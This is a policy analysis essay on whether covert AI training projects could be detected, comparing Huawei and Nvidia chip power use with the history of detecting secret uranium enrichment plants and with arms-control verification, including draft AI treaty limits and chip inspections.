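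Huawei's extra power use matters less for generating attempts, which is a form of inference, than for ordinary training. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Huawei's 950DT chip uses about as much energy per token in inference as Nvidia's GB300. Suppose a project on Nvidia's machines spent half its energy on ordinary training and half on generating attempts. If Huawei's machines needed 2.3 times as much energy for the training and the same amount for the attempts, they would use 1.65 times as much overall. A shift toward generating attempts makes a project harder to recognize but not necessarily smaller, because the attempts still take chips and power.

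A rival also needs computing after training. A company with many chips can run many copies of its best model to speed up its own research, and Epoch AI expects this to matter much more in the next few years. A hidden site just large enough to train a model may be too small to run that many copies.

### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The most detailed attempt to think through a covert AI project is a supplement to *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a scenario about slowing AI development published by the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without decisive action by the American and Chinese governments, but they delay it until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues present the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

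In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100e, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Roughly half of the world's total goes to AI research, so the covert project has about a two-hundredth as much computing as open research. The scenario forecasts slow progress for the project, on the view that computing is a key driver of progress. The project's speed also depends on how many better algorithms leak to it.

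The cancellation formula can be used to estimate roughly how much leaks could help. If the project learned every new method and research computing translated directly into capability, making up for a 200-fold disadvantage would take ln(200) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.8 years, at a threefold yearly gain and 2.3 years at a tenfold gain. Even then, the project would only have reached the level open research had at the start. Without leaks, it would have to find the methods itself, with far fewer chips for experiments.

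The plan calls for all AI research to be public, which makes leaks more likely. In response, it has the open projects advance mainly by using more computing and less by finding better algorithms, because a covert project can learn a new training method by reading about it but can't get another hundred million chips that way.

The authors think someone would very likely detect a covert project of 500,000 H100e. It would draw about 425 MW with Colossus 2's hardware, or about 1,050 MW with Horinger's. Chips in 2029 should need less power. Leaked methods could also make the project much smaller. After one year of tenfold progress, 50,000 H100e could do the training that took 500,000 before. That would take about 43 MW with Colossus 2's hardware or 105 MW with Horinger's, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a state could hide a site with 100,000 H100e, twice as many.

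## What the detection of uranium enrichment plants shows

Uranium enrichment is the closest precedent for this problem. Like a training run, it yields the same product whether the equipment is efficient or wasteful, and governments have spent decades looking for other states' secret plants. Some of those plants used at least fifty times as much electricity as others for the same output, a much larger efficiency gap than the one between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips.

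### One product, several methods

About 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier but chemically identical. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors, and to about 90 percent for weapons.

Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU), much as AI developers measure training in FLOP. The number of SWU depends on how much material goes in and comes out, and on how enriched it is:

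SWU = P × V(product) + W × V(waste) − F × V(feed)

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

P, W and F are the kilograms of enriched product, waste and natural uranium, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. For 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, roughly enough for one bomb, the formula gives just under 5,000 SWU if the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235. A training presentation from Los Alamos National Laboratory uses 5,000 SWU as a rule of thumb.

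The older of the two main methods, gaseous diffusion, pumps a uranium gas through porous membranes. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily, but the difference is so small that reaching even reactor grade takes some 1,400 stages, each with its own compressor. A gas centrifuge instead spins the gas at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions per minute, which drives the heavier molecules toward the wall. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, diffusion takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU and modern centrifuges about 50. The Italian energy research agency ENEA (2007) gives nearly the same figures.

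A plant's average power then follows from its yearly output:

average power = SWU per year × kWh per SWU ÷ 8,760 hours

| Method | Energy per SWU | Power for one bomb's worth a year (5,000 SWU) |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation | about 25,000 kWh | 14 MW |
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,500 kWh | 1.4 MW |
| Early centrifuges (Pakistan's P-2) | about 350 kWh | 200 kW |
| Modern centrifuges | 50 kWh | 30 kW |

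The fiftyfold gap between diffusion and centrifuges applies only to modern commercial machines. A state building its first secret plant would more likely have something like the P-2 centrifuge, which Pakistan based on an early European design. Habib (2007), in *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, estimates that a plant with 1,000 P-2s would draw about 200 kW and cover 500 square meters. At that power, it would be only about seven times as efficient as diffusion, but many ordinary buildings would still use more electricity.

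Real diffusion plants were far larger than the one in the table. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, on the American plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Kemp writes that a centrifuge plant that enriches enough uranium for one bomb a year would fit into a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and cost as little as $20 million.

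### Reading a diffusion plant from its power lines

In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt recounts how the CIA estimated the electricity supply of Soviet nuclear sites in the Urals. In August 1958 his colleague Charles Reeves, who had once managed Boston's electricity from a control room, came across a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk*. It showed the control room for the Urals grid, with a large diagram of power stations, substations and transmission lines on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters.

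Reeves recognized one hydroelectric station because a Soviet trade journal had published a diagram of its connections. Two other stations on the wall seemed to have five and eight generators, which matched what a British delegation had seen in 1957. He then traced the power lines outward from these stations, using more than a hundred Soviet publications, reports from returning prisoners of war, and photographs from camera balloons. One book gave the length of a line running "to Sverdlovsk" as 102 miles. Reeves measured that distance along the railroad and reached Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant, rather than Sverdlovsk.

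In April 1959, Reeves estimated that the plant received 1,000 MW, give or take 15 percent, about half as much as Oak Ridge. Photographs taken by an American U-2 spy plane that July showed that the estimate was only about 10 percent too high. Epoch AI's power estimates for data centers, which rely on modern satellite images, have a wider margin of error.

This was easier than it would be for AI because the CIA already knew where the plant was and how it worked, and because the plant used a large share of the region's electricity. The CIA estimated from aerial photographs that the Urals had about 6,500 MW of generating capacity, so Verkh Neyvinsk alone used around 15 percent of it. The reference run would use a far smaller share of China's electricity, even on Huawei's machines.

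To estimate an enrichment plant's output, knowing the enrichment method was as important as knowing how much power the plant used. At 2,500 kWh per SWU, 1,000 MW would produce about 3.5 million SWU a year, or enough for 700 bombs. If half of that electricity had instead gone to machines as efficient as modern centrifuges, the output would have been 25 times as large. Similarly, an analyst studying Horinger has to know which chips are installed there as well as how much power they use.

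Electricity use also did not reveal what a site was for. Reeves found that a closed complex near Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 MW, but the CIA needed the U-2 photographs to learn that it built and stored nuclear weapons. Even good photographs took months to interpret, partly because Soviet engineers had not copied American designs. In the CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods*, Lowenhaupt recalls expecting them to reveal a plant's power use, layout and size almost at once.

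Observers can also check on a diffusion plant by the heat it gives off. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, cited free thermal images from the Landsat 8 satellite as evidence that a Chinese enrichment plant was probably still operating.

### Why centrifuge plants are hard to find

A centrifuge plant lacks most of these clues. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp in Physics Today (2008), a diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts of electricity per square meter of floor, while a typical centrifuge plant uses about 160, roughly as much as a restaurant kitchen or cafeteria. Infrared cameras therefore can't pick out a centrifuge plant among other buildings.

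The plant also leaks very little. Most of its pipes are below atmospheric pressure, so a crack tends to let air in rather than uranium gas out. According to Wood, Glaser and Kemp, detectors more than a few kilometers away can't pick up the tiny amounts that do escape. Habib found that radio emissions from the plant's electric motors could be detected at a range of about 0.5 to 3 km if the operator didn't shield the motors. Both methods can help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but they aren't much use for searching a whole country.

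In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that nearly any state could develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or restricted materials, and that secret programs are extremely hard to find. He therefore wants governments to rely less on restricting technology and more on removing states' reasons for wanting the bomb.

Centrifuges need uranium in the form of a gas, so every centrifuge program also needs a plant that converts uranium into that gas. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6*, suggests searching for those conversion plants instead. Escaped gas reacts with moisture in the air to form a dust called uranyl fluoride, which comes only from uranium processing. In MIT News' *Explained*, a 2018 interview, Kemp proposes placing cheap, solar-powered sensors around a country to detect this dust, then using weather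 data to trace it back to a few buildings. Nobody had such a sensor at the time. *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs* (2016) warns that states could take simple countermeasures, and concludes that long-term verification will have to rely on other methods.

### How Natanz, Fordow and Yongbyon came to light

Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and parts in 1987 from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had copied European designs. The program stayed secret for more than 15 years. In August 2002, non-government sources revealed the site at Natanz, and in February 2003 Iran confirmed that it was building two centrifuge plants there, according to Physics Today.

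In September 2009, Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that it was building a second enrichment plant, now known as Fordow. Days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that it was inside a mountain near the city of Qom. American officials said that their intelligence agencies had been following it for years and that Iran had disclosed it because it realized they knew. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. At 200 watts each, as in Habib's model, they would draw only 600 kW, so the plant's electricity use is unlikely to have revealed it.

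Construction is more visible than operation, as it is with data centers. Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory* (2021) describes another underground project near Natanz, a hall for assembling centrifuges. Satellites couldn't image the inside of the mountain, but because analysts already knew where to look, they could estimate from the work around it that Iran needed another 18 to 24 months to finish.

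North Korea surprised outsiders with a uranium enrichment plant at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site. By July 2008, American officials had reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korean documents, but no evidence of an enrichment plant had emerged. In November 2010, North Korea showed the plant to visiting American scientists. One of them, Siegfried Hecker, had expected a few small groups of centrifuges but saw a modern hall that his hosts said held 2,000, according to Deccan Herald.

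The hall was in an area where North Korea had once made reactor fuel. 38 North's *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021) traces how the country renovated the old buildings and added new ones. Satellites could photograph all of this, but building work at a nuclear complex can have many purposes. An observer would have even less reason to suspect a Chinese developer that put AI chips into an existing data center.

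AFP's *New North Korean uranium plant in operation* (2014) cites a South Korean newspaper report that infrared cameras had detected heat from a new group of centrifuges at the Yongbyon plant, which outsiders already knew about. The newspaper report relied on one unnamed official. If it was right, infrared cameras can sometimes detect centrifuges, at least when analysts know which building to watch and can compare it with earlier images.

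The purpose of a suspicious building can also remain uncertain for years. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018), an American research group, described significant doubts about whether a site at Kangson, near Pyongyang, was a second enrichment plant. 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued that it was something else, and pointed out that fences, underground structures and visits by dignitaries are common at important North Korean institutions of all kinds.

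### A reply to Kemp

Other researchers are more hopeful. According to *Detecting Undeclared Reprocessing and Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, these plants give off weak signals, but commercial satellite images, more sensitive air sampling and the growing amount of public information should help inspectors. Even Kemp thinks intelligence agencies have some chance of finding secret production because it takes many people and a lot of time, although he considers such intelligence unreliable in closed societies such as North Korea.

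Baker (2023) reports in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that inspectors under the older system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons repeatedly missed secret plants. But in each known case, others discovered the weapons program or the state gave it up before it had a bomb. A plant that is very hard to detect from a distance can therefore still be discovered before the state has a bomb.

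This record is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, partly because it can include only programs that eventually became known. Iraq's program also stopped because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, not because anyone had correctly identified its main enrichment plant. There would be less time for such luck with AI, since the reference training run takes four months, while Iran's program stayed secret for more than 15 years.

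### The power-hungry plant that analysts missed

Iraq's enrichment program is the most useful comparison for AI because its main method, electromagnetic separation, was extremely inefficient. This method shoots a beam of charged uranium atoms through a strong magnetic field, where the lighter atoms follow a tighter curve and land in a separate collector. The United States used machines of this type, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and abandoned them soon afterward. The World Nuclear Association estimates that they use about ten times as much energy as diffusion.

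Iraq started working on the method in 1982. Davis and Kay explain in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it suited Iraq, which had cheap electricity and large hydroelectric plants that stood idle much of the time. Both took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, and Kay led three of the teams. They estimate that the whole nuclear program employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers and may have cost $5 to 10 billion.

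The main plant was at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad. It had a 175 MW substation, and two buildings with 132 transformers of 1 MW each stood on either side of the main hall. At full capacity, the plant would have made 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. Habib's centrifuge plant would make a similar amount, 25 kg, with 200 kW. Tarmiya's substation could supply almost 900 times as much power, although the plant might not have used all of it.

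American analysts had seen the site but thought it was probably a centrifuge or missile factory. Early in the war, a plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Hundreds of people then rushed to remove equipment, which convinced the Americans that the site was important. They destroyed it in large air raids, still without knowing what it was for. Inspectors on the ground worked out its purpose in 1991, with help from a defector who said he had been an electrical engineer on the project. When another team tried to inspect equipment at a military compound in June, it saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back, and Iraqi guards fired on the inspectors photographing them. Iraq then admitted to the program.

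According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, intelligence agencies had assumed that they would detect such a large, energy-intensive project early and that no one would choose a method from the Second World War. Davis and Kay call overlooking the project a "major prewar intelligence error" and blame independent experts as well as governments. Some experts still found the program hard to believe after inspectors had begun to uncover it.

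The analysts also had an outdated picture of the method. Iraq had added modern electronics and computer-assisted manufacturing, and aimed to keep its machines running more than half the time. Davis and Kay consider the failure to allow for such improvements an important part of the error. Someone judging Huawei's chips by their first failed training runs could make a similar mistake, since better software can raise utilization without changing the chips.

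Iraq disguised Tarmiya, which made the analysts' job harder. It powered the plant through an underground line from a larger substation several kilometers away, and it closed off the whole surrounding area instead of installing the fences and air defenses that analysts expect at a weapons plant. The Middle East Policy Council notes that the United States had given Iraq satellite intelligence during the Iran-Iraq War, so Iraqi officials had a good idea of what American satellites could see.

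Purchases abroad were another chance to detect the program. The magnets needed iron cores several meters across, so Iraq's state electricity company ordered roughly shaped pieces from a European foundry and finished them in Iraq. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, describes this concealment as critical to keeping the program secret. Export controls didn't help detect the program because the method used parts that any research laboratory could buy.

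At least one person guessed correctly. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) recounts that an Iraqi engineer visited CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1979 and asked detailed questions about a large magnet. Gsponer, a physicist there, concluded that Iraq wanted to build calutrons, and tried without success to interest arms-control experts. Erkman and colleagues suspect that Western governments knew about the program and let it continue, but an honest mistake is more likely, given Davis and Kay's account of surprised experts.

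### How well the comparison fits AI

The efficiency gap between Huawei's and Nvidia's chips is too small to hide a training run the way centrifuges could hide uranium enrichment. A centrifuge plant could match the output of a 1,000 MW diffusion plant using about 20 MW, and a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year could be hidden in an ordinary building. The reference run needs a large site on either company's machines if the developer keeps it in one place. It needs 450 MW on Huawei's machines, and a chip would have to be about 45 times as efficient as Huawei's to bring that down to the detection threshold of about 10 MW.

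Better training methods could save that much within a few years, so they resemble the centrifuge more closely than better chips do. They can also spread much as centrifuge designs did. Khan's blueprints gave Iran and Libya designs that had taken European engineers years to develop, although both countries still had to build the machines.

Data centers also give off much more heat than centrifuge plants of the same size. A 2,000-square-meter, 10 MW data center uses 5,000 watts per square meter, half as much as a diffusion plant but about 30 times as much as a centrifuge plant. Huawei's hardware could spread the same power over about four times as many racks. If the building grew in proportion, it would use about 1,250 watts per square meter, still eight times as much as a centrifuge plant. Less efficient chips can therefore spread their heat over a larger area, whereas the less efficient enrichment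 method concentrates more heat in the same space. This removes part of the advantage that the chips' higher power use gives an observer with a thermal camera.

Enrichment plants are rare. The World Nuclear Association counts only a handful of companies that sell enrichment, and the two largest outside China, Russia's Rosatom and the European company Urenco, have four plants each. Showing that an unknown building enriches uranium is therefore an important discovery in itself. Data centers are so common that an analyst learns little by showing that one more building is full of computers. They also leave no trace, comparable to uranyl fluoride, that would distinguish secret training from ordinary work.

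The purpose of a known enrichment plant can still be unclear. Enriching a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes about 140,000 SWU, and the same amount of work could produce uranium for 28 bombs. Wood, Glaser and Kemp note that a centrifuge plant could switch from reactor fuel to weapons material within days. A commercial data center could similarly switch from serving users to training, so knowing its location and size would not rule out a forbidden training run.

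Working slowly at a small site is less practical in AI than in enrichment, which helps observers. A state with half as many centrifuges can run them for twice as long, and the uranium it made in the first year will be just as useful in the second. An AI developer that trains for twice as long may end up with an outdated model. A rival that wants to compete at the frontier therefore has more reason to build a large site. One that only wants to reach a fixed, dangerous capability can use a smaller site for longer, as a state enriching uranium can.

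Tarmiya is most comparable to an AI training site in its power supply. Its 175 MW substation could nearly have supported the reference run on Nvidia's machines, yet analysts who saw the buildings didn't work out their purpose because they had ruled out the enrichment method Iraq was using. Iraq accepted that method's inefficiency because it had spare electricity and wanted technology it could build itself. China has similar reasons to use Huawei's chips, but analysts already expect it to do so, so they are unlikely to repeat exactly the same error.

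An analyst who counts only sites with the newest chips might dismiss a large building full of older ones, such as Ascend 910Bs, as too slow for serious training, although Meituan probably used chips of that class to train LongCat-2.0.

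## What arms-control treaties add to outside observation

A government watching a rival from outside gets no help from it, but a treaty can oblige the rival to stop hiding things, declare what it has and let inspectors in. The United States and the Soviet Union started with a ban on hiding because it didn't require either side to let anyone into its territory.

### Rules against hiding

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) led to two agreements in 1972, one on missile defenses and the other on long-range missiles. According to the US Department of State's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, the agreements followed intensive research into checking compliance without entering the other side's territory. Both rely on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other sensors. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or impede them by deliberate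 concealment.

The two sides repeated these promises in SALT II, the 1979 *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. The US Senate never ratified it, but both governments largely kept to its limits until 1986. The ban on concealment did not require either side to change its usual construction practices. Under a similar rule for AI, China could keep putting roofs over its data centers but could not disguise one as an aluminum smelter.

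SALT II also dealt with a limit of satellites, which could photograph a missile silo but not show how many warheads were inside. The treaty therefore counted launchers by type. Once a side had tested a type of launcher with a multiple-warhead missile, every launcher of that type counted as holding such a missile. A side that wanted an exception had to make the difference visible. For example, the Soviet Union agreed to alter 31 tanker aircraft so that the United States could see they couldn't serve as bombers.

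### Declarations and inspections

START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty on AI, cites START I as a precedent. The two sides exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their weapons, shared almost all their missile test data, and carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. An earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors outside former missile factories weigh and scan departing vehicles, but not go inside.

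A treaty that requires declarations makes outside observation more useful. Without one, an American analyst who finds one more Chinese data center has learned little. If China had to declare every site with AI chips, an undeclared site full of them would be a violation whatever the chips were doing. The analyst would only have to show that the chips were there, which an inspector could confirm by looking.

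### How much is missing, and for how long

The IAEA can't account for every gram of nuclear material, so it aims to detect when a state diverts a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). It also aims to detect the diversion before the state could turn the material into a weapon. That gives it about a month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

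An AI treaty could define a significant quantity of chips as the number that can complete a forbidden run in a given time. Completing the reference run in 120 days at 40 percent utilization would take 96,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 309,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs. A treaty could set a different quantity for each chip, as the IAEA already does for plutonium and uranium. The deadline for detecting missing chips would have to be well under 120 days, since the model may be finished by then.

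### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows how a country can violate a treaty that has no verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons program, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the laboratory, and it could take a complaint only to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Much of what outsiders later learned came from defectors, starting with the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989. Russia's president acknowledged the program in 1992.

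The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections. In *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks article, Daley (2026) attributes this partly to disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls, and partly to the technology. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Like a silo, a large data center is easy to see, but its purpose is as hard to determine as a fermenter's.

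### What the AI proposals ask for

Proposals for AI treaties rely more on inspectors and chip records than on satellites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that Wasil and colleagues, in an early survey (2024), expected physical inspections to need some more research but no fundamental breakthrough. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras right away. The inspectors would track chips rather than search for secret data centers.

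Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could eventually check compliance on its own:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a cluster's power use
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The three layers that depend on people could start soonest, while the technical ones still need a lot of research. Satellite images are only a supplement in this scheme, so the larger footprint of inefficient chips would help detection less than it does without a treaty.

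The draft treaty has the most specific rules. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require inspectors' approval for those above 10^22. Models that existed before the treaty could get at most 10^23 FLOP of further training. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be at a declared site. Each state would submit a register of these chips within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and announce transfers two weeks ahead.

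Satellites would probably miss a 120-day run of 10^24 FLOP on either company's machines because it would draw less than half a megawatt. Even the register might be too slow, since 1,000 missing H100s could complete the forbidden run in 12 days, using 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilization. The draft therefore also gives inspectors continuing access to declared sites.

For undeclared sites, the draft treaty provides challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects a violation. The accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the treaty's council would first have to agree unanimously, and its initial members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for these inspections, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its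 council vote to stop it.

The two governments have agreed on much less so far. After a September 2026 summit, they announced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). In November they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this will work.

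### What a 100 MW limit would do

Suppose a treaty limited each data center to 100 MW of IT power. The computing this allows depends on the hardware:

peak speed = power limit ÷ power per unit of speed

The same power limit at each site would allow the American side 2.3 times as much computing as the Chinese side. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 machines need 0.81 watts per TFLOP/s and would reach about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s under that limit, while Huawei's CloudMatrix machines need 1.87 watts per TFLOP/s and would reach 5.3 × 10^19. At 40 percent utilization, the reference run would take 234 days on Nvidia's machines and 540 on Huawei's.

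Counting chips would be worse for China, because the gap in performance per chip is larger than the efficiency gap. The table shows the largest training run that one site could complete in 120 days under three limits, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and 40 percent utilization.

| Limit per site | On Nvidia's machines | On Huawei's machines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW of IT power | 5.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
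| 100,000 chips | 10.4 × 10^26 FLOP | 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP |

A limit on the FLOP of each run would also treat both sides equally. But the fairer units are harder to check. An inspector can verify a power limit with a meter on the site's power line. To verify a FLOP limit, the inspector needs records of what the chips did, which may contain trade or military secrets.

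Limits on peak speed are a compromise, because an inspector can calculate the speed from the number and type of chips without knowing what the chips are computing. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals, one to ban more than 10^19 FLOP/s and another to ban more than 10^20. If these figures refer to 16-bit peak speed, a site at the lower limit would draw 8 MW with Nvidia's machines and 19 MW with Huawei's. Satellites start to miss sites at around 10 MW, so they could probably detect a violation on Huawei's hardware but might miss one on Nvidia's. A site at the higher limit would draw 81 MW with Nvidia's machines and 187 MW with Huawei's, and satellites could probably find either.

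A seemingly neutral unit can favor one side. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed. Sixteen H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years by training in 8 bits at 50 percent utilization, but Huawei 910C chips with the same rated capacity would take four years because they must train in 16 bits. The memory limit is also stricter for Huawei. Each 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them would exceed the limit even though they are only about as fast as nine H100s.

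Negotiators could make a power limit fairer by allowing 100 MW for sites with Nvidia's chips and 230 MW for sites with Huawei's. China would then gain by secretly filling a 230 MW site with smuggled Nvidia chips. As SALT II's counting rule suggests, the treaty could count every site as if it held the most efficient chips its owner might have, unless the owner lets inspectors check. China would then get the higher limit only at sites it opened to inspectors.

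Any power limit also allows more computation as chips become more efficient, which gives developers a reason to improve them. Similarly, after the Washington Treaty of 1922 limited warships by weight, naval designers saved weight wherever they could. The draft treaty would prevent such improvements by banning research on more efficient AI chips, because these chips make a data center easier to hide. The ban would lock in Huawei's disadvantage, so China seems unlikely to agree without getting something in return, such as legal access to better chips.

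### More sites, but not more spot checks

The side with less efficient hardware has more to declare. Suppose each side wanted a total capacity of 1 million H100e, measured by 16-bit speed, and no site could exceed 100 MW. This would take about 400,000 Nvidia chips at eight sites, or nearly 1.3 million Huawei chips at 19 sites. Inspectors would have more than twice as many sites to visit in China, and China would have to open more sites to foreigners.

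However, they wouldn't have to check more chips. Suppose a state secretly removed enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP in 120 days at 40 percent utilization. That would be 2.4 percent of its capacity with either company's hardware. Inspectors could pick chips at random from the register and ask to see each one. The number of checks they need is:

n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

P is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip, and f is the share that is missing. For a 95 percent chance, about 120 checks are enough in either country. The inspectors would also have to watch for dummy chips and make sure nobody moves chips between sites during the inspection.

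This calculation covers only registered chips. A state could also never register some chips and run them at small secret sites. But according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), violators would still want to use large monitored clusters to help with their work, which gives inspectors another chance to catch them.

### Openness and weakness

A state may refuse inspections even if it does not intend to cheat. In "Why Arms Control Is So Rare", the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the access needed to show compliance can also reveal weaknesses that an adversary could exploit in a crisis or war. Daley applies this to AI. An inspector who checks a training run might also learn how quickly a state can mobilize its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do military work.

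A side with less efficient chips might have more to lose from inspections. The peak speeds of Huawei's chips are already public, so inspectors would learn little new from seeing the machines. But utilization, breakdowns and the number of working chips are mostly secret, and American officials could use them to judge which export controls hurt most. A list of declared sites would also show a saboteur where to strike. But proof that China was far behind could reassure Washington and weaken the case for racing ahead.

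Verification looks promising because outsiders can notice a large training run before the model is finished, and better satellites and automated analysis let states check more without entering sensitive sites. Daley considers an agreement plausible if each side values a warning about the other's large runs more than the chance to surprise the other with its own. Such an agreement would require both sides to declare large runs in advance but would not limit their size.

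Daley's main objection is that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. The software that detects a forbidden run can also be used to infer a laboratory's schedule from power readings and chip failures. A state that fears this shares less data. Its rival then becomes less certain and demands more access, which makes the first state more fearful. The side that is ahead may also see no reason to give warning if it expects its lead to last.

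How much uncertainty to accept in verifying a treaty is a political decision. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but neither number followed from the science. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year did not ban underground tests. Negotiators of an AI treaty could deadlock in the same way over how large a hidden data center to tolerate. Opponents could cite the conditions that make hiding one easiest, such as efficient smuggled chips in a disused mine, and declare any treaty unverifiable.

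To reduce this problem, Daley wants states to test monitoring systems together before they negotiate, and to measure what each system leaks as well as what it detects. An international group of scientists did similar work before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but it took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also calls for verification research that both countries can trust.

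Enforcing export controls could give inspectors some practice in the meantime. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspections as an established but invasive way to confirm where exported chips are, and suggests that methods developed for this purpose could later support AI agreements. But inspectors would practice mainly on American chips, while a treaty would also have to cover Huawei's.
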